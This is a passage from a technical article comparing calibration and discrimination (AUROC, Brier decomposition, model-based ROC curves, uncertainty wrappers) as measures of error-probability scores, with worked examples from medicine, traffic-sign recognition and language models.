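For B, the chance that the first output comes from the upper group and the second from the lower is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. Multiplying this by $0.42\times0.98$ gives 0.0659. Ties within the two groups contribute 0.0223, and half of that counts, so the numerator is 0.0770. Dividing by 0.09 gives 0.856, which matches a direct count of pairs.

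Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls an AUROC calculated this way an "implied AUC". He works on credit risk, where a bank has assigned default probabilities to its current borrowers but doesn't yet know which will default.

The formula has a shorter version. AUROC exceeds one half by half the difference between two shares, the pairs in which the error has the higher score and those in which it has the lower. For two outputs with $p_1>p_2$, the chance that only the first is wrong exceeds the chance that only the second is wrong by

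$$p_1(1-p_2)-p_2(1-p_1)=p_1-p_2.$$

Averaging over all draws gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{E\,|p_1-p_2|}{4\,\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}.$$

At a given base rate, the AUROC of a calibrated score depends only on the average distance between the stated probabilities of two random outputs. For A this distance is zero, so the AUROC is 0.5. For B, two random outputs fall in different groups 32% of the time, and their probabilities are then 0.4 apart, so the average distance is 0.128.

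### The supposed limit of 0.83

Suppose a calibrated system uses every error probability between 0 and 1 equally often. Half of its outputs are then wrong. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{1/3}{4\times\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac56\approx0.83.$$

Some medical researchers have treated this number as a general limit. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (Chen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2016) reports that Diamond claimed to have proved that a perfectly calibrated model can achieve an AUROC of at most 0.83, and that he concluded models must trade calibration against discrimination. His proof assumed uniformly distributed probabilities. Jiang and colleagues accept the limit and describe it as the result for a complementary pair of triangular distributions. The uniform case produces such a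 pair, because the density of errors rises in proportion to $p$ and the density of correct outputs falls in proportion to $1-p$.

B is already a counterexample, since it is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.856. Chen and colleagues give a more general one, based on several normally distributed biomarkers. In its simplest form, a system computes a signal $x$ with a standard deviation of 1. The signal has a mean of 0 for correct outputs and a mean of $d$ for errors. Its AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An S-shaped curve turns the signal into a perfectly calibrated error probability:

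$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=d\,x-\frac{d^2}{2}+\log\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}$$

The curve is strictly increasing, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. The AUROC is 0.64, 0.86 and 0.98 for $d$ equal to 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and calibration is perfect in all three cases.

Jiang and colleagues also use simulated models to support the trade-off. Models with an AUROC of about 0.83 were well calibrated on a standard goodness-of-fit test, while those with an AUROC of about 0.96 were not. Because these were different models, the comparison does not show that recalibrating the ones with the higher AUROC would have lowered it. A strictly increasing recalibration could not have lowered it.

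A calibrated score can reach an AUROC of 1 only if every stated probability is 0 or 1. If a calibrated system states a 0.3 probability of error for a group of outputs, the group contains both errors and correct outputs, and their tied scores keep the AUROC below 1. The same happens if the system states a different probability for each output, because some correct outputs will then score higher than some errors. The cause is the score's limited ability to separate errors from correct outputs, not calibration. For example, a classifier that states 0.01 for every negative case and 0.011 for every positive one is miscalibrated but has an AUROC of 1. Recalibration would change those values to 0 and 1 and leave the AUROC at 1.

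A narrower range of stated probabilities also limits the AUROC that a calibrated score can reach. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the system never states a probability above 0.5. Its AUROC is highest, at 0.944, if it states 0.5 for 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and 0 for the other 8,000. If a developer reported perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.97 with the same base rate and maximum, at least one of those claims would have to be wrong.

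### The model-based ROC curve

An evaluator who has outcomes can use the link as a check on calibration. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, propose drawing two ROC curves for the same cases. The ordinary curve uses the observed outcomes. The model-based curve uses the stated probabilities in their place, so an output with an error probability of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of an error and 0.7 of a correct output. At threshold $t$, its two rates are

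$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{1}(p_i>t)}{\sum_i p_i},\qquad \text{false alarm rate}=\frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\mathbf{1}(p_i>t)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

If the score is calibrated, the two curves coincide except for chance differences.

The method helps to explain why AUROC falls when a model moves to a new population. In their illustration, a single predictor $X$ has a standard normal distribution, and the model correctly states a risk of $1/(1+e^{-X})$. Sadatsafavi and colleagues then apply the unchanged model to four populations:

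| New population | Observed AUROC | AUROC from the model-based curve |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| $X$ varies half as much | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| $X$ has half the effect on the outcome's log-odds | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

Someone who saw only the observed AUROC could not tell the second population from the third. When $X$ varies less, the cases are more alike and harder to rank, but the stated risks are still correct. When $X$ has a weaker effect, the model exaggerates the differences between cases. Of these two changes, only the reduced variation in $X$ moves the model-based curve, because the curve depends on the stated risks and not on the outcomes.

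A system can have matching curves and still be miscalibrated. If it stated 0.30 for all 10,000 outputs, both curves would be the diagonal even though only 10% of the outputs were wrong. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the average stated probability equals the base rate, and show that the two conditions together guarantee calibration. A theorem from Gneiting and Vogel explains why. The ROC curve, the distribution of scores and the base rate jointly determine how many errors there are at each score, so when both conditions hold, the observed errors must be distributed exactly as the stated probabilities imply.

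An evaluator should compare the whole curves, not just the areas under them. C is badly miscalibrated, but the area under its model-based curve is 0.858, almost the same as the observed 0.856. The curves are further apart than the areas suggest. For a safety function that rejects the upper group, the model-based curve has a hit rate of 0.91 and a false alarm rate of 0.19, while the observed rates are 0.84 and 0.13.

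Sadatsafavi and colleagues turned the two conditions into a statistical test that, unlike ECE, needs no bins. They measure the gap between the average stated probability and the base rate, and the area between the two curves. They repeatedly simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities to learn how large these would be by chance, then combine the two results into a single p-value.

They tested it in simulations with 45 combinations of miscalibration and sample size. Every distortion preserved the ranking of the probabilities, so the ROC curve never changed and the AUROC stayed at 0.740. The model-based curve generally changed. One distortion was S-shaped and left the average and the overall slope intact. With 1,000 cases, the combined test detected it more than 99% of the time, as did the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common test that compares stated and observed rates in ten groups. A likelihood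 ratio test that checks only for a wrong average or slope detected it 22% of the time.

In the simulations, the combined test's comparison of averages missed distortions that left the average unchanged, and its comparison of curves missed those that multiplied all the odds by the same factor. The simulations used only one predictor, and the test assumes independent outcomes. A small p-value also doesn't measure how serious the miscalibration is, because the test will detect even a trivial departure in a large enough sample.

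### Resolution as a gap in means

When the scores are calibrated, Murphy's resolution divided by the uncertainty term equals the average score of the errors minus the average score of the correct outputs.

If the score is calibrated, an output with stated probability $p$ is wrong with probability $p$. The average score among errors is therefore $E[p^2]/\bar{y}$, and among correct outputs it is $(\bar{y}-E[p^2])/(1-\bar{y})$. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

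$$\frac{E[p^2]-\bar{y}^2}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}=\frac{\mathrm{RES}}{\mathrm{UNC}}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the stated probabilities, which equals the resolution when every stated probability matches its observed rate. B's errors have an average score of 0.356, and its correct outputs average 0.072. The gap is 0.284, and $0.0256/0.09$ is also 0.284.

Medical statisticians call this gap the discrimination slope. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* defines it as the difference in mean predicted risk between people with and without the disease. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* equates the difference between two models' slopes with the difference between their Brier scores, scaled by the uncertainty term. It also relates the difference in slopes to the share of variation a model explains. On that reading, B explains 28% of the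 variation in whether outputs are wrong.

The equality with Brier scores holds only for calibrated models. C's Brier score is worse than a constant forecast's, so the equality would give C a negative slope, but its slope is 0.028. The slope is Yates's covariance divided by the uncertainty term, so it depends on the scale of the stated probabilities, which is why C's slope is about a tenth of B's.

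Resolution and AUROC can rank scores differently even when the scores are calibrated. Resolution is half the average squared distance between two stated probabilities, while AUROC depends on the average unsquared distance. Squaring gives more weight to large distances, so resolution favours a score that identifies a few errors with near certainty.

Suppose score D assigns an error probability of 1 to 400 outputs, all of them wrong, and 0.0625 to the other 9,600, of which 600 are wrong. D is perfectly calibrated. Its resolution is 0.034, compared with 0.026 for B, but its AUROC is only 0.70. A safety function using D could reject 400 errors with no false alarms, but it could not distinguish the remaining 600 errors from the correct outputs. Using B, it could catch 840 errors, with 1,160 false alarms.

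Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the discrimination component of the Brier score as an alternative to AUROC, partly because of Hand's objection that AUROC in effect weighs missed errors against false alarms differently for different scores. In one forecasting contest, they found that AUROC was strongly associated with the discrimination component but only weakly with the Brier score as a whole. Cases like D may therefore be uncommon in practice, but a single contest is weak evidence for that.

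### When a ROC curve is concave

The shape of a ROC curve also contains some information about calibration. Each group of tied outputs adds a straight segment to the curve. The segment's height is the group's share of all errors, and its width is the group's share of all correct outputs. Its slope is therefore the ratio of those shares, known as the likelihood ratio, which also equals

$$\frac{\bar{y}_k/(1-\bar{y}_k)}{\bar{y}/(1-\bar{y})},$$

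the odds of an error in group $k$ divided by the odds of an error overall. B's upper group has a slope of $0.84/0.129$, or about 6.5. Its lower group has a slope of $0.16/0.871$, or about 0.18.

The curve begins with the highest scores and works down. It is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, exactly when the observed error rate never falls as the score rises. Gneiting and Vogel prove this for both discrete and continuous scores. (Machine-learning papers often call the same curves convex.)

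A calibrated score always satisfies the condition, because its observed error rate equals the score. A clear departure from concavity is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but a concave curve isn't evidence of calibration, since B and C have the same one.

A non-concave ROC curve is a warning sign for a safety function with a threshold, because it means that some outputs below a possible threshold are more likely to be wrong than some above it. Gneiting and Vogel quote medical researchers who consider direct use of such a score "unethical when applied to medical decisions". Chen and colleagues require a concave curve for their recalibration methods and call this property rationality.

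Non-concave curves arise easily. If the scores of errors and of correct outputs are both normally distributed, the curve is concave only when their standard deviations are equal. Suppose the scores of correct outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of errors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If 10% of all outputs are wrong, about 4.5% of those that score −1/3 are wrong. Correct outputs hardly ever score as low as −3, so about 40% of the outputs with that score are wrong, yet a safety function that rejects only high scores would accept them.

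In small samples, chance alone almost always makes the ROC curve non-concave. Recalibrating the scores with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm from the previous section corrects this. The resulting ROC curve is the concave hull of the original, the smallest concave curve lying on or above it.

Gneiting and Vogel illustrate this with twelve observations, six of them positive, at seven score values. The observed rates, from the lowest score to the highest, are 0, 1, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The algorithm merges the second, third and fourth values into a group with a rate of 1/3, and the AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.81. The AUROC can change because merging creates ties and so is not one of the strictly increasing transformations that leave AUROC unchanged.

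### When the base rate changes

A system might make more errors after deployment than it did in testing. Suppose the base rate of errors doubles from 10% to 20%, but the score distributions for errors and for correct outputs each stay the same. Tasche calls this label shift. B's upper group still contains 84% of the errors and 12.9% of the correct outputs, so the ROC curve doesn't change and the AUROC stays at 0.856.

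B is no longer calibrated after the change. Of 10,000 new outputs, 2,000 are wrong. The lower group contains about 7,289 outputs, of which 320 (4.4%) are wrong, instead of the stated 2%. The upper group contains about 2,711, of which 1,680 (62%) are wrong, instead of the stated 42%. The ECE rises from zero to 0.072.

The Brier score rises too, from 0.064 to 0.106. Prati and Johari show that this kind of change does not affect the average squared error within each class. For B, that average is 0.436 for errors and 0.023 for correct outputs at either base rate. The Brier score weights these two averages by class size, so it depends on the base rate.

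Under label shift, a developer can repair the calibration with an estimate of the new base rate and no further outcomes. Tasche gives a standard correction, which amounts to multiplying the odds of every stated probability by the same factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\bar{y}_{\text{new}}/(1-\bar{y}_{\text{new}})}{\bar{y}/(1-\bar{y})}$$

The factor is $0.25/0.111$, or 2.25. Multiplying the odds by it turns a probability of 0.02 into 0.044 and 0.42 into 0.62. This preserves the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC doesn't change.

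Many other adjustments would also bring the average to 0.20. Multiplying the stated probabilities themselves by 1.557 does so, for example, but it gives 0.031 and 0.654, which imply an AUROC of 0.885. Label shift cannot change AUROC, so this adjustment must be wrong if label shift occurred.

The base rate can also double if users start to ask harder questions, so that 45% of the outputs fall in B's upper group instead of 20%, while the error rate within each group stays the same. B then remains perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC changes.

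| Situation | Base rate | Error rate, lower group | Error rate, upper group | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In testing | 10% | 2% | 42% | 0.856 | 0 |
| Label shift | 20% | 4.4% | 62% | 0.856 | 0.072 |
| More outputs in the upper group | 20% | 2% | 42% | 0.809 | 0 |

Applying the label-shift correction in the last situation would make a calibrated score miscalibrated. If label shift and harder questions are the only two possibilities, a developer can tell them apart without checking any answers by counting the outputs in the upper group, which holds 27% of outputs under label shift and 45% with harder questions. Real changes may combine the two, and then the developer needs a sample of checked outputs from each group.

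## The case for calibration: a stated probability must match the error rate

Safety engineers use error probabilities in calculations, and a calculation needs numbers of the right size. The expected harm from accepting a set of outputs, for example, is

$$\text{expected harm}=\sum_i p_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the harm that output $i$ does if it is wrong. If every probability is too low by a factor of ten, the expected harm is too low by the same factor. Score C ranks outputs as well as B does, but its stated probabilities average 0.9% when 10% of the outputs are wrong. If each accepted error costs €100, an operator who relied on C would expect 10,000 outputs to cost €8,800. They would actually cost €100,000.

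Calibration also lets an operator limit the error rate among accepted outputs. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the safety function accepts an output only if its stated error probability is at most 0.05. If the score is calibrated, the error rate among accepted outputs equals the average of their stated probabilities, which cannot exceed 0.05. This holds however badly the score discriminates. With B, the safety function accepts the 8,000 outputs in the lower group, and 2% of them are wrong. With A, it rejects every output, which is safe but leaves the operator with nothing to use. With C, whose highest stated probability is 0.04, it accepts all 10,000 outputs, and 10% of them are wrong, twice the limit.

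A developer could avoid this by checking a sample of C's outputs and setting the threshold between the two groups. But the developer would be getting the error rates from the sample because C's stated probabilities are wrong, which in effect recalibrates C at one threshold.

### The argument in medicine

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration* that poor calibration can make a prediction model "clinically useless or even harmful". They compare two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation study of 2 million British patients, NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention. NICE Framingham would select 206, so a health service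 that chose it for its higher AUROC would treat almost twice as many men.

Some users need the probability itself. A couple deciding whether to start fertility treatment wants to know their chance of a live birth, and an exaggerated figure gives them false hope even if the model ranks couples perfectly. Steyerberg and colleagues make the same point about telling cancer patients their prognosis. They add that a clinic with limited resources needs a model that discriminates well, because it must pick out the patients at highest risk.

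Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average stated probability equal the base rate, which is enough to predict the total number of errors. Weak calibration also requires that the probabilities are not, on the whole, too extreme or too moderate. Moderate calibration is the usual sense of the term, and the 5% budget relies on it. Strong calibration requires the stated probability to match the error rate for every combination of input values, which they consider unattainable. Score A is moderately calibrated. It would fail the strong test if the inputs can be used to identify which outputs are in B's upper group, because A gives those outputs a 10% chance of error and 42% of them are wrong.

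### The argument for language models

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every language-model evaluation to include calibration because people and software act on a model's confidence. Users tend to trust a wrong answer that sounds certain, such as an invented court decision. In a chain of AI agents, confidence determines whether the system acts, asks the user or stops, so an overconfident mistake in one component carries over to the next. Researchers also rely on confidence when they use one model to grade another or to produce training data.

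They rank AUROC lower, as "less interpretable and less useful for deployment", because it depends only on the order of the stated confidences, not their size. This limitation matters most to a user who sees one answer at a time and has no others to rank it against.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, also put ECE before AUROC. They tested confidence scores on nine small open models, and their results on a set of advanced mathematics problems show how far the two measures can diverge. One score was the probability the model assigned to its entire response. This is a product of many word probabilities, so it is close to zero for a long response. Wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones and so received lower scores, which gave an AUROC of 0.79. The ECE was 0.50 because the scores were close to zero while half the answers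 were right. A variant of their proposed method had a lower AUROC of 0.68 but a better ECE of 0.22.

Those ECE figures apply only to the test. Li and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the answers were wrong, and a different base rate would change the ECE. They also argue, correctly, that AUROC is weak evidence of reliability when users ask questions unlike those in the test, but a calibration result from the same test may not hold for those questions either.

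### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019), of the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, introduced a safety component based on the argument for calibration in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. Nobody can prove that a learned model will be correct in every situation, so they argue that safety-related systems need "dependable statistical statements" about how likely each output is to be wrong.

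An uncertainty wrapper treats the model as a black box and estimates the error probability from the model's operating conditions, which the Fraunhofer researchers call quality factors. For a camera that reads traffic signs, these might include rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. The developer collects outputs whose correctness is known, along with the quality factors for each, and fits a decision tree. The tree splits the outputs by one factor at a time, for example by whether there is more than a certain amount of rain, so that outputs with similar error rates end up in the same final group, called a leaf.

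The developer then counts the errors in each leaf on a second dataset, which must represent the intended conditions of use and must not have influenced the tree. The wrapper doesn't state the observed error rate. It states an upper bound, which Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, call a dependable estimate if it is justified at a chosen confidence level. For a leaf with $k$ errors among $n$ outputs, a standard bound at confidence level $\gamma$ is the value $u$ that solves

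$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}u^j(1-u)^{n-j}=1-\gamma.$$

If the true error rate were $u$ or higher, a count as low as $k$ would have a probability of at most $1-\gamma$. B's lower group has 160 errors among 8,000 outputs, so at a confidence level of 99.9% the wrapper's stated probability would be about 0.025 instead of 0.020. With 8 errors among 400 outputs, it would be about 0.05. The wrapper is deliberately miscalibrated slightly towards caution, and the margin shrinks as the developer collects more data. The confidence level applies to each leaf separately, so in a tree with 100 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 10%.

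A separate part of the wrapper checks whether the model is being used where its developers intended. In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give three example estimates for a detected 50 km/h sign, at a confidence level of 99.99%. The bound is 0.2% in dry weather inside the intended area and 1.7% with 7 mm of rain an hour. It is 100% for a car whose coordinates are in New York, outside that area, so the wrapper gives no assurance in that case.

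These bounds are used in decisions that need an absolute level of risk, which a score that only ranks outputs cannot provide. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) proposes that a vehicle accept more uncertainty when the driving situation is less dangerous. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) combines test results with evidence from operation to argue that a component meets a numerical safety target.

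### Unspecificity, unreliability and overconfidence

The wrapper studies report the terms of Murphy's decomposition under different names and split the reliability term by direction. The table shows their measures for C and for the first example in this account, in which the stated probabilities were 0.05 and 0.50 and the observed rates were 0.05 and 0.30.

| Wrapper measure | Meaning | Score C | Score stating 0.05 and 0.50 |
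|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Uncertainty term | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Unspecificity | Refinement | 0.0644 | 0.0800 |
| Unreliability | Reliability term | 0.0292 | 0.0080 |
| Overconfidence | Part of unreliability from understated error rates | 0.0292 | 0 |

Overconfidence counts only the groups whose stated probability is too low:

$$\mathrm{OC}=\sum_{k:\,P_k<\bar{y}_k}\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-\bar{y}_k)^2.$$

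The rest of the unreliability is underconfidence. ECE does not distinguish it from overconfidence, but the difference matters for a safety function with a risk budget. An overconfident score can make the function accept outputs whose risk exceeds the budget, while an underconfident one makes it reject outputs it could have accepted. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues therefore call overconfidence the "more serious" part in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023).

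That judgement assumes rejecting an output is safe. In the cardiovascular example, overestimating risk led to unnecessary treatment, so a cautious probability did not ensure a safe outcome.

Like ECE, the overconfidence measure can be tiny even when a small risk is seriously understated, and squaring the gaps makes it smaller still. For example, an overconfidence of 0.000007 could mean that a tenth of the outputs have an error rate 0.8 percentage points higher than stated. If the stated rate for those outputs were 0.8%, the actual rate would be double that.

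### Traffic signs seen more than once

A car's camera photographs the same sign repeatedly as the car approaches, so a system can combine several readings. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) studies how to attach an error probability to the combined answer. The researchers took 1,307 series of photographs of German traffic signs and added artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects, based on German weather records and street locations. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. They made 28 versions of each calibration and test series, each with different conditions, and took ten consecutive images from each version.

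The neural network misread 7.89% of individual images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57%. The researchers compared five ways to estimate the chance that the vote was wrong. The simplest used the ordinary wrapper's estimate for the latest image. Three combined the estimates for all the images so far by taking their product, maximum or minimum. The fifth was a new wrapper whose tree also used information about the series, such as the share of readings that agreed with the vote. Its bounds had a confidence level of 99.9%, and each leaf contained at least 200 calibration images.

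| Error probability for the vote | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest estimate | 0.0498 | 0.0487 | 0.00112 | 0.000039 |
| Product | 0.0490 | 0.0434 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Maximum | 0.0588 | 0.0488 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Minimum | 0.0481 | 0.0466 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
| New wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0346 | 0.00101 | 0 |

The variance is 0.0526 in every row because the votes are the same.

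Multiplying the uncertainty estimates gives a better Brier score than taking their maximum, but almost all of the product's unreliability is overconfidence. Multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent. Three estimates of 8% multiply to about 0.05%, but if dirt on the lens caused the first misreading, it will probably cause the next two. The maximum is much too cautious and almost never understates the risk. Groß and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge uncertainty estimates by the Brier score alone.

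The new wrapper had the best result on every measure. Its lowest bound on the error probability was 0.72%, which applied to 65.9% of cases, so a safety function that allows an error probability of up to 1% could accept at least those. If the bound holds, rejecting the remaining third would catch at least 91% of the errors but would also reject about 30% of the correct votes.

However, the calibration images were not independent. A single series could contribute ten images in each of 28 versions, so 200 images in a leaf might come from only a few signs. The true confidence level could be lower than 99.9% as a result.

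Jöckel and colleagues ran into this problem in a study of flow cytometry, a technique that measures the cells in a blood sample one at a time. They built wrappers around small neural networks that identified white blood cell types, using samples from 100 healthy donors. The calibration data contained about 2.3 million measured events from only 33 donors. When the researchers combined the bounds for individual cells into a range for the share of each cell type, the range was too narrow for some test samples. They suggest that dependence between cells from the same donor may have caused this.

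Unreliability can also mislead when methods differ in how many distinct probabilities they produce. Gerber and colleagues compared a decision tree with smoother alternatives for a pedestrian detector in a simulated city. A random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 against 0.122) but much higher unreliability (0.113 against 0.0007), so they judged it less attractive in many cases. However, a forest can produce a different probability for almost every output, and Murphy's formula then counts nearly the whole Brier score as miscalibration. Unreliability made up 95% of the forest's Brier score and more than 99.9% for the two methods based on soft decision trees, which suggests that grouping forecasts by their exact probability exaggerated the miscalibration of all three. Comparing the methods with the same bins, or with CORP, would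 be fairer.

### The constant forecast

One objection is that a constant forecast, such as score A, is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. In the traffic-sign study, a system that stated 0.0557 for every vote would have had no unreliability and no overconfidence. Its Brier score, 0.0526, would also have been better than the maximum's.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy, but they call a model that hedges on every answer a calibration failure. By their own definition, such a model is calibrated if its stated doubt matches its error rate. Their main example, a model that tends to be less confident when it is wrong, also depends on discrimination as well as calibration.

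The wrapper studies report unspecificity as well as unreliability, so their results can be used to answer the objection. The constant forecast would have an unspecificity of 0.0526, which equals the variance and is the worst possible value. The new wrapper's unspecificity is 0.0346. Jöckel and colleagues call using the overall error rate for every output a "naïve approach", and the wrapper's tree is meant to improve on it.

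A constant forecast is also less safe than it appeared under the 5% budget. If the operator raised the budget to 10%, a safety function using A would accept all 10,000 outputs. The average error rate would be within the budget, but 2,000 of the accepted outputs would have an error rate of 42%. If those outputs all affected the same users or arose in the same weather, the average would understate the risk to those users or in that weather.

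Anyone who gives this reply accepts that calibration is not enough, because unspecificity measures something other than calibration. Kläs and Jöckel attribute resolution to the clustering of inputs and reliability to the calibration step. Most of the improvement in the traffic-sign study came from the clustering. The new wrapper's Brier score was 0.0142 lower than that of the latest estimate, and 0.0141 of this was a reduction in unspecificity.

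A defender of calibration can still insist on limiting overconfidence first and reducing unspecificity only within that limit. In the flow-cytometry results for natural killer cells, the two best wrappers used the same quality factors but handled the network's answer differently. One had the lower unspecificity (0.00374 against 0.00402) and the better Brier score (0.00429 against 0.00438), but its overconfidence was more than twice as high (0.00024 against 0.00010). Someone who puts limiting overconfidence first would choose the other wrapper, even though it separates errors from correct outputs less well.

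## The case for discrimination: errors must be separable from correct outputs

A safety function lowers the error rate only if it rejects a larger share of the errors than of the correct outputs. Let $h$ be its hit rate, $f$ its false alarm rate, and $e$ the error rate among the outputs it accepts. With a base rate of $\bar{y}$,

$$\frac{e}{1-e}=\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\times\frac{1-h}{1-f}.$$

If $h=f$, the last factor is 1 and the accepted outputs have the same error rate as the full set. The formula has no calibration term. Score B's upper group holds 84% of the errors and 12.9% of the correct outputs, so rejecting that group makes the last factor 0.18 and lowers the error rate from 10% to 2%. Score A is the calibrated constant, so a safety function that uses it can only reject outputs at random, and the error rate stays at 10%.

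Knowing the average error rate doesn't help to find the errors. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-3.5 predict the winners of American football games over nine weeks. Its estimates implied that 67.1% of its predictions would be right, and 66.4% were, but the closeness of those averages doesn't help to identify which third of the predictions were wrong.

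*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a lack of discrimination as a more serious fault than poor calibration. Poor calibration leads a user to misread a confidence score, but a score with no discrimination contains no information about which outputs are more likely to be correct. Recalibration can often correct poor calibration, but it does little to improve discrimination because it mostly leaves the order of the outputs unchanged.

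### The parallel in psychology

Psychologists have long studied metacognition, people's judgement of their own thinking, by asking them to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish bias, the tendency to be over- or underconfident, from sensitivity, the ability to give correct answers higher ratings than wrong ones. Many psychologists call this sensitivity "resolution", but they usually mean discrimination in general, not the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score.

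In one of Fleming and Lau's examples, a woman gives every correct answer a 90% chance of being right and every wrong answer an 80% chance. Only 60% of her answers are right, so she is badly overconfident. But her AUROC is 1, and anyone who accepted only her 90% answers would never accept an error.

Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, explain why this ability matters. On an exam that penalises wrong answers but not blanks, a student who discriminates perfectly answers every question she knows and leaves the rest blank, which gives her the highest score her knowledge allows. A student with the same knowledge but poor discrimination loses marks by submitting wrong answers and withholding right ones. Similarly, a safety function must either release or withhold each output.

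Much of this research measures discrimination with a statistic called gamma. Among pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, gamma is the share in which the correct answer has the higher rating minus the share in which the wrong answer does. Without ties, gamma is twice the AUROC minus 1. With ties, the two can move in opposite directions, because gamma leaves tied pairs out. In Higham and Higham's invented data for a person who recalls 30 of 50 words, reducing the confidence scale from ten levels to two raises gamma from 0.90 to 0.93 but lowers the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.84. The lower AUROC better reflects the lost information.

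Discrimination also depends on how well people do the task. Someone who guesses at random between two options can't know which guesses were lucky. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend a measure that compares a person's discrimination with the best possible for someone of the same skill. This correction helps in comparing how well two models judge themselves. An operator who needs to catch errors can ignore it, because an error does the same harm whether the model judged itself badly or faced a hard task.

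Not all psychologists rank discrimination above calibration. Fleming and Lau call both important and criticise researchers who prefer measures of sensitivity only because they are free of bias. The exam example gives a better reason to prefer them, but it applies only when somebody must decide which answers to submit.

### A calibrated model that withholds half its correct answers

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the fullest version of the argument as it applies to language models in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They consider factual questions with clear answers, which a model must answer without a search engine. They define calibration and discrimination in the usual way and illustrate the difference with a constant forecast like score A.

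In their view, models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognising what they don't know. They conjecture that models may be unable to separate truths from errors perfectly. If so, a model can eliminate its errors only by also withholding some correct answers, a loss they call the "utility tax".

Yona and colleagues estimated the size of this loss by simulating 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew a confidence between 0 and 1 for each correct answer from Beta(1.8, 1.0), which favours high values, and for each wrong answer from Beta(1.0, 1.3), which favours low values. They chose these distributions, which overlap widely, to resemble published results from real language models. They then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which reduced a smoothed version of ECE to about 0.014. Finally, they raised the confidence threshold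 step by step and counted the correct and wrong answers that remained.

The model, which had an AUROC of 0.71, had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Yona and colleagues estimate that the same reduction would require withholding about 28% of correct answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and less than 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

The first result can be checked from the two distributions. A wrong answer exceeds threshold $t$ with probability $(1-t)^{1.3}$, and a correct one with probability $1-t^{1.8}$. To cut the errors from 25% to 5%, only one wrong answer in five can pass, which requires a threshold of 0.71. About 46% of the correct answers exceed that threshold, so about 54% are lost, close to the reported figure. The recalibration hardly affects this result because it keeps the answers in nearly the same order.

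However, the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model leaves unanswered. On the reported figures, the model answers 36% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and leaves 59% unanswered, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the operator wants no more than 5% of the given answers to be wrong, the two distributions imply that the model must withhold about 97% of its correct answers. Poor discrimination therefore makes the model withhold many more correct answers than the headline figure suggests.

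### What the loss depends on

The 52% is the false alarm rate at one point on the ROC curve, where the hit rate is 0.80. Another curve with the same AUROC can have a different false alarm rate at that hit rate.

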